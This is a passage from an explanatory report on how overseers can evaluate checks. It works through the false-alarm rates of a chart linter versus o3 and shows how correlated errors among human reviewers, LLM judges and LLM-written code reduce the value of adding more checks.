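If the owner wants the bucket to be private, the overseer can correct the configuration, deploy the bucket with only a test file in it, and try to open that file from an outside computer without logging in. This tests the environment as well as the specification, before any real records are at risk. Comparing the live system with its configuration every night can then detect later changes.

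Even if the bucket is meant to be public, its contents remain a risk. A clerk can upload a client list by mistake, and checking the configuration won't reveal it, so someone also has to review what goes into the bucket.

### What false alarms cost

Misviz's results on synthetic charts show how much the choice of checker can matter when most charts are sound. The paper doesn't report the *false alarm rate*, the share of sound charts that a checker flags, but it can be calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

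Let m be the share of test charts that are misleading, r the recall, p the precision and f the false alarm rate. Correct alarms make up mr of all charts, so false alarms make up mr(1 − p)/p. Every error is either a missed chart or a false alarm, which gives

1 − accuracy = m(1 − r) + mr(1 − p)/p

The linter, using true axis metadata, had an accuracy of 69.4%, a precision of 99.7% and a recall of 52.2%. For OpenAI's o3, the figures were 68.2%, 78.4% and 69.2%. Therefore:

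- linter: 0.306 = m × (0.478 + 0.0016), so m = 0.64
- o3: 0.318 = m × (0.308 + 0.191), so m = 0.64

Both calculations imply that about 64% of the test charts were misleading. They should agree, because both checkers were tested on the same charts. Dividing the false alarms by the share of ordinary charts gives a false-alarm rate of f = mr(1 − p)/[p(1 − m)], which is about 0.3% for the linter and 34% for o3.

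Few organisations would expect 64% of their charts to mislead. If 50 charts in a batch of 1,000 are misleading, the same rates give:

| Checker | Misleading charts caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linter | 50 × 0.522 = 26 | 950 × 0.0028 = 3 | 26 of 29, or 90% |
| o3 | 50 × 0.692 = 35 | 950 × 0.336 = 319 | 35 of 354, or 10% |

If a person needs ten minutes to check each alarm, the linter's alarms take about five hours and o3's take 59. Finding each of the nine additional misleading charts therefore takes about six extra hours. That may be worthwhile for charts that a minister will use, but probably not for routine internal reports.

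Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made the same argument about software that looks for break-ins to computer systems. When break-ins are rare, a detector's false alarm rate limits its usefulness more than its detection rate does. According to *Lessons from building static analysis tools at Google*, a set of notes on an article about the company's practice, Google wants the share of code review warnings that developers don't act on to stay below 10%. Even if people acted on every correct alarm, the linter would be close to that limit and o3 would be far beyond it.

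The calculation depends heavily on the assumption that 5% of charts are misleading. A checker's alarms are mostly right only if that share exceeds f/(r + f), which is 0.5% for the linter and 33% for o3. In the COVID-19 collection that Blasilli and Angelini used, 24% of posts were labeled misleading, and even at that rate most of o3's alarms would be wrong.

The linter's low false alarm rate also depends on having the true axis metadata and on checking charts from the generator the team tuned its rules for. On real charts, where software had to read the axes from images, the same method gives false alarm rates of 27% for the linter and 31% for o3. In a batch with 50 misleading charts, the linter would catch 10 of them and raise 257 false alarms, while o3 would catch 45 and raise 298. An overseer who has only images should therefore prefer o3 to this linter.

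Newer models may do better than o3, which dates from 2025, but the newer ones Seto and colleagues tested still raised many false alarms on corrected charts.

### When a second inspection helps

Suppose that one check misses a fault with probability a, and another misses it with probability b. The probability that both miss it is

a × (probability that the second check misses it, given that the first did)

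This equals ab only if the misses are independent, meaning that the second check is as likely to miss a fault the first check missed as any other fault. For the linter and o3, ab is 0.478 × 0.308 = 0.147, so both would miss about 7 of the 50 misleading charts. Without independence, the number could be anywhere from 0 to 15. Misviz's overall scores don't narrow this range because they don't show which charts each checker missed.

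When two checks miss errors for the same reason, the share that both miss can be much higher than ab. Imagine 100 misleading charts and two checks that each miss 20 of them. If the misses are independent, about four charts get past both checks. Now suppose someone altered the data behind 15 of the charts before the system wrote the specification, and neither check has access to the original records. Both checks miss all 15. Each also misses five of the other 85, but they rarely miss the same ones, so about 15 charts get past both.

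A third check that misses the same errors would also miss those 15 charts, although we would expect fewer than one to remain if the checks were independent. Comparing the data with the original register could catch all 15.

Even without a shared blind spot, some faults are harder to find than others. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, let each check have a different probability of missing each fault. Averaged over all faults, the probability that both miss is

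ab + covariance

where a and b are now the average miss rates. The covariance is positive if the same faults tend to be hard for both checks, and negative if each check is good at finding what the other misses. If someone repeats the same check, the covariance becomes the variance of its miss rates, which can't be negative. Repetition therefore never does better than independence would predict, and does worse whenever some faults are harder than others.

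Littlewood and colleagues applied this to an experiment in which students looked for 16 planted faults in two simulated railway signalling programs. A group of 27 read the code, and a group of 36 tested what the programs did. This resembles the choice between inspecting a specification and inspecting its artifact.

| Checks | Estimated share of faults missed by both | Share if independent |
|---|---|---|
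| Reading the code twice | 24.4% | 18.1% |
| Testing twice | 30.6% | 23.3% |
| Reading once and testing once | 18.9% | 20.6% |

The mixed pair did best because the methods had different weaknesses. On faults involving the labels for train routes, readers missed 70% and testers 29%. On the other faults, readers missed 33% and testers 55%.

This is useful evidence for combining code review with inspecting the result, but nobody in the experiment used both methods. Littlewood and colleagues estimated the combined figures by multiplying the two groups' miss rates for each fault. They also planted only faults that either method could find, so the experiment included nothing like altered data.

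Adding more language models as reviewers is a weaker way to get independent evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391. A standard formula turns this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

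9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas we would expect fewer than one if their errors were independent. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. People often disagree about these sentences, so the numbers may not apply to charts or queries.

But other studies have found similar overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten model judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones, and that the overlap was stronger among the most accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer. Changing the type of automated judge may not be enough either, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two different kinds made many of the same mistakes.

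Having several models write the revenue query separately has a similar weakness. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain that independent failures would have allowed. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had already found in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that programs written separately by people often fail on the same inputs. One cause is that different programmers read an ambiguous requirement the same way. Five models could likewise all count refunded invoices as revenue, a mistake that a written definition of revenue from the finance department would prevent.

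An organisation can measure how much its checks overlap by planting faults and recording which ones each check misses. If two checks miss F₁ and F₂ of T faults, and their misses are independent, they should have about F₁F₂/T missed faults in common. Nogueira and colleagues used this baseline for failed tests. With 50 planted faults, a linter that misses 24 and a human reviewer who misses 15 should have about seven missed faults in common. If they have 14 in common, the reviewer finds only 10 of the 24 faults that the linter misses, instead of about 17. A check that uses different evidence might then add more than the reviewer does.
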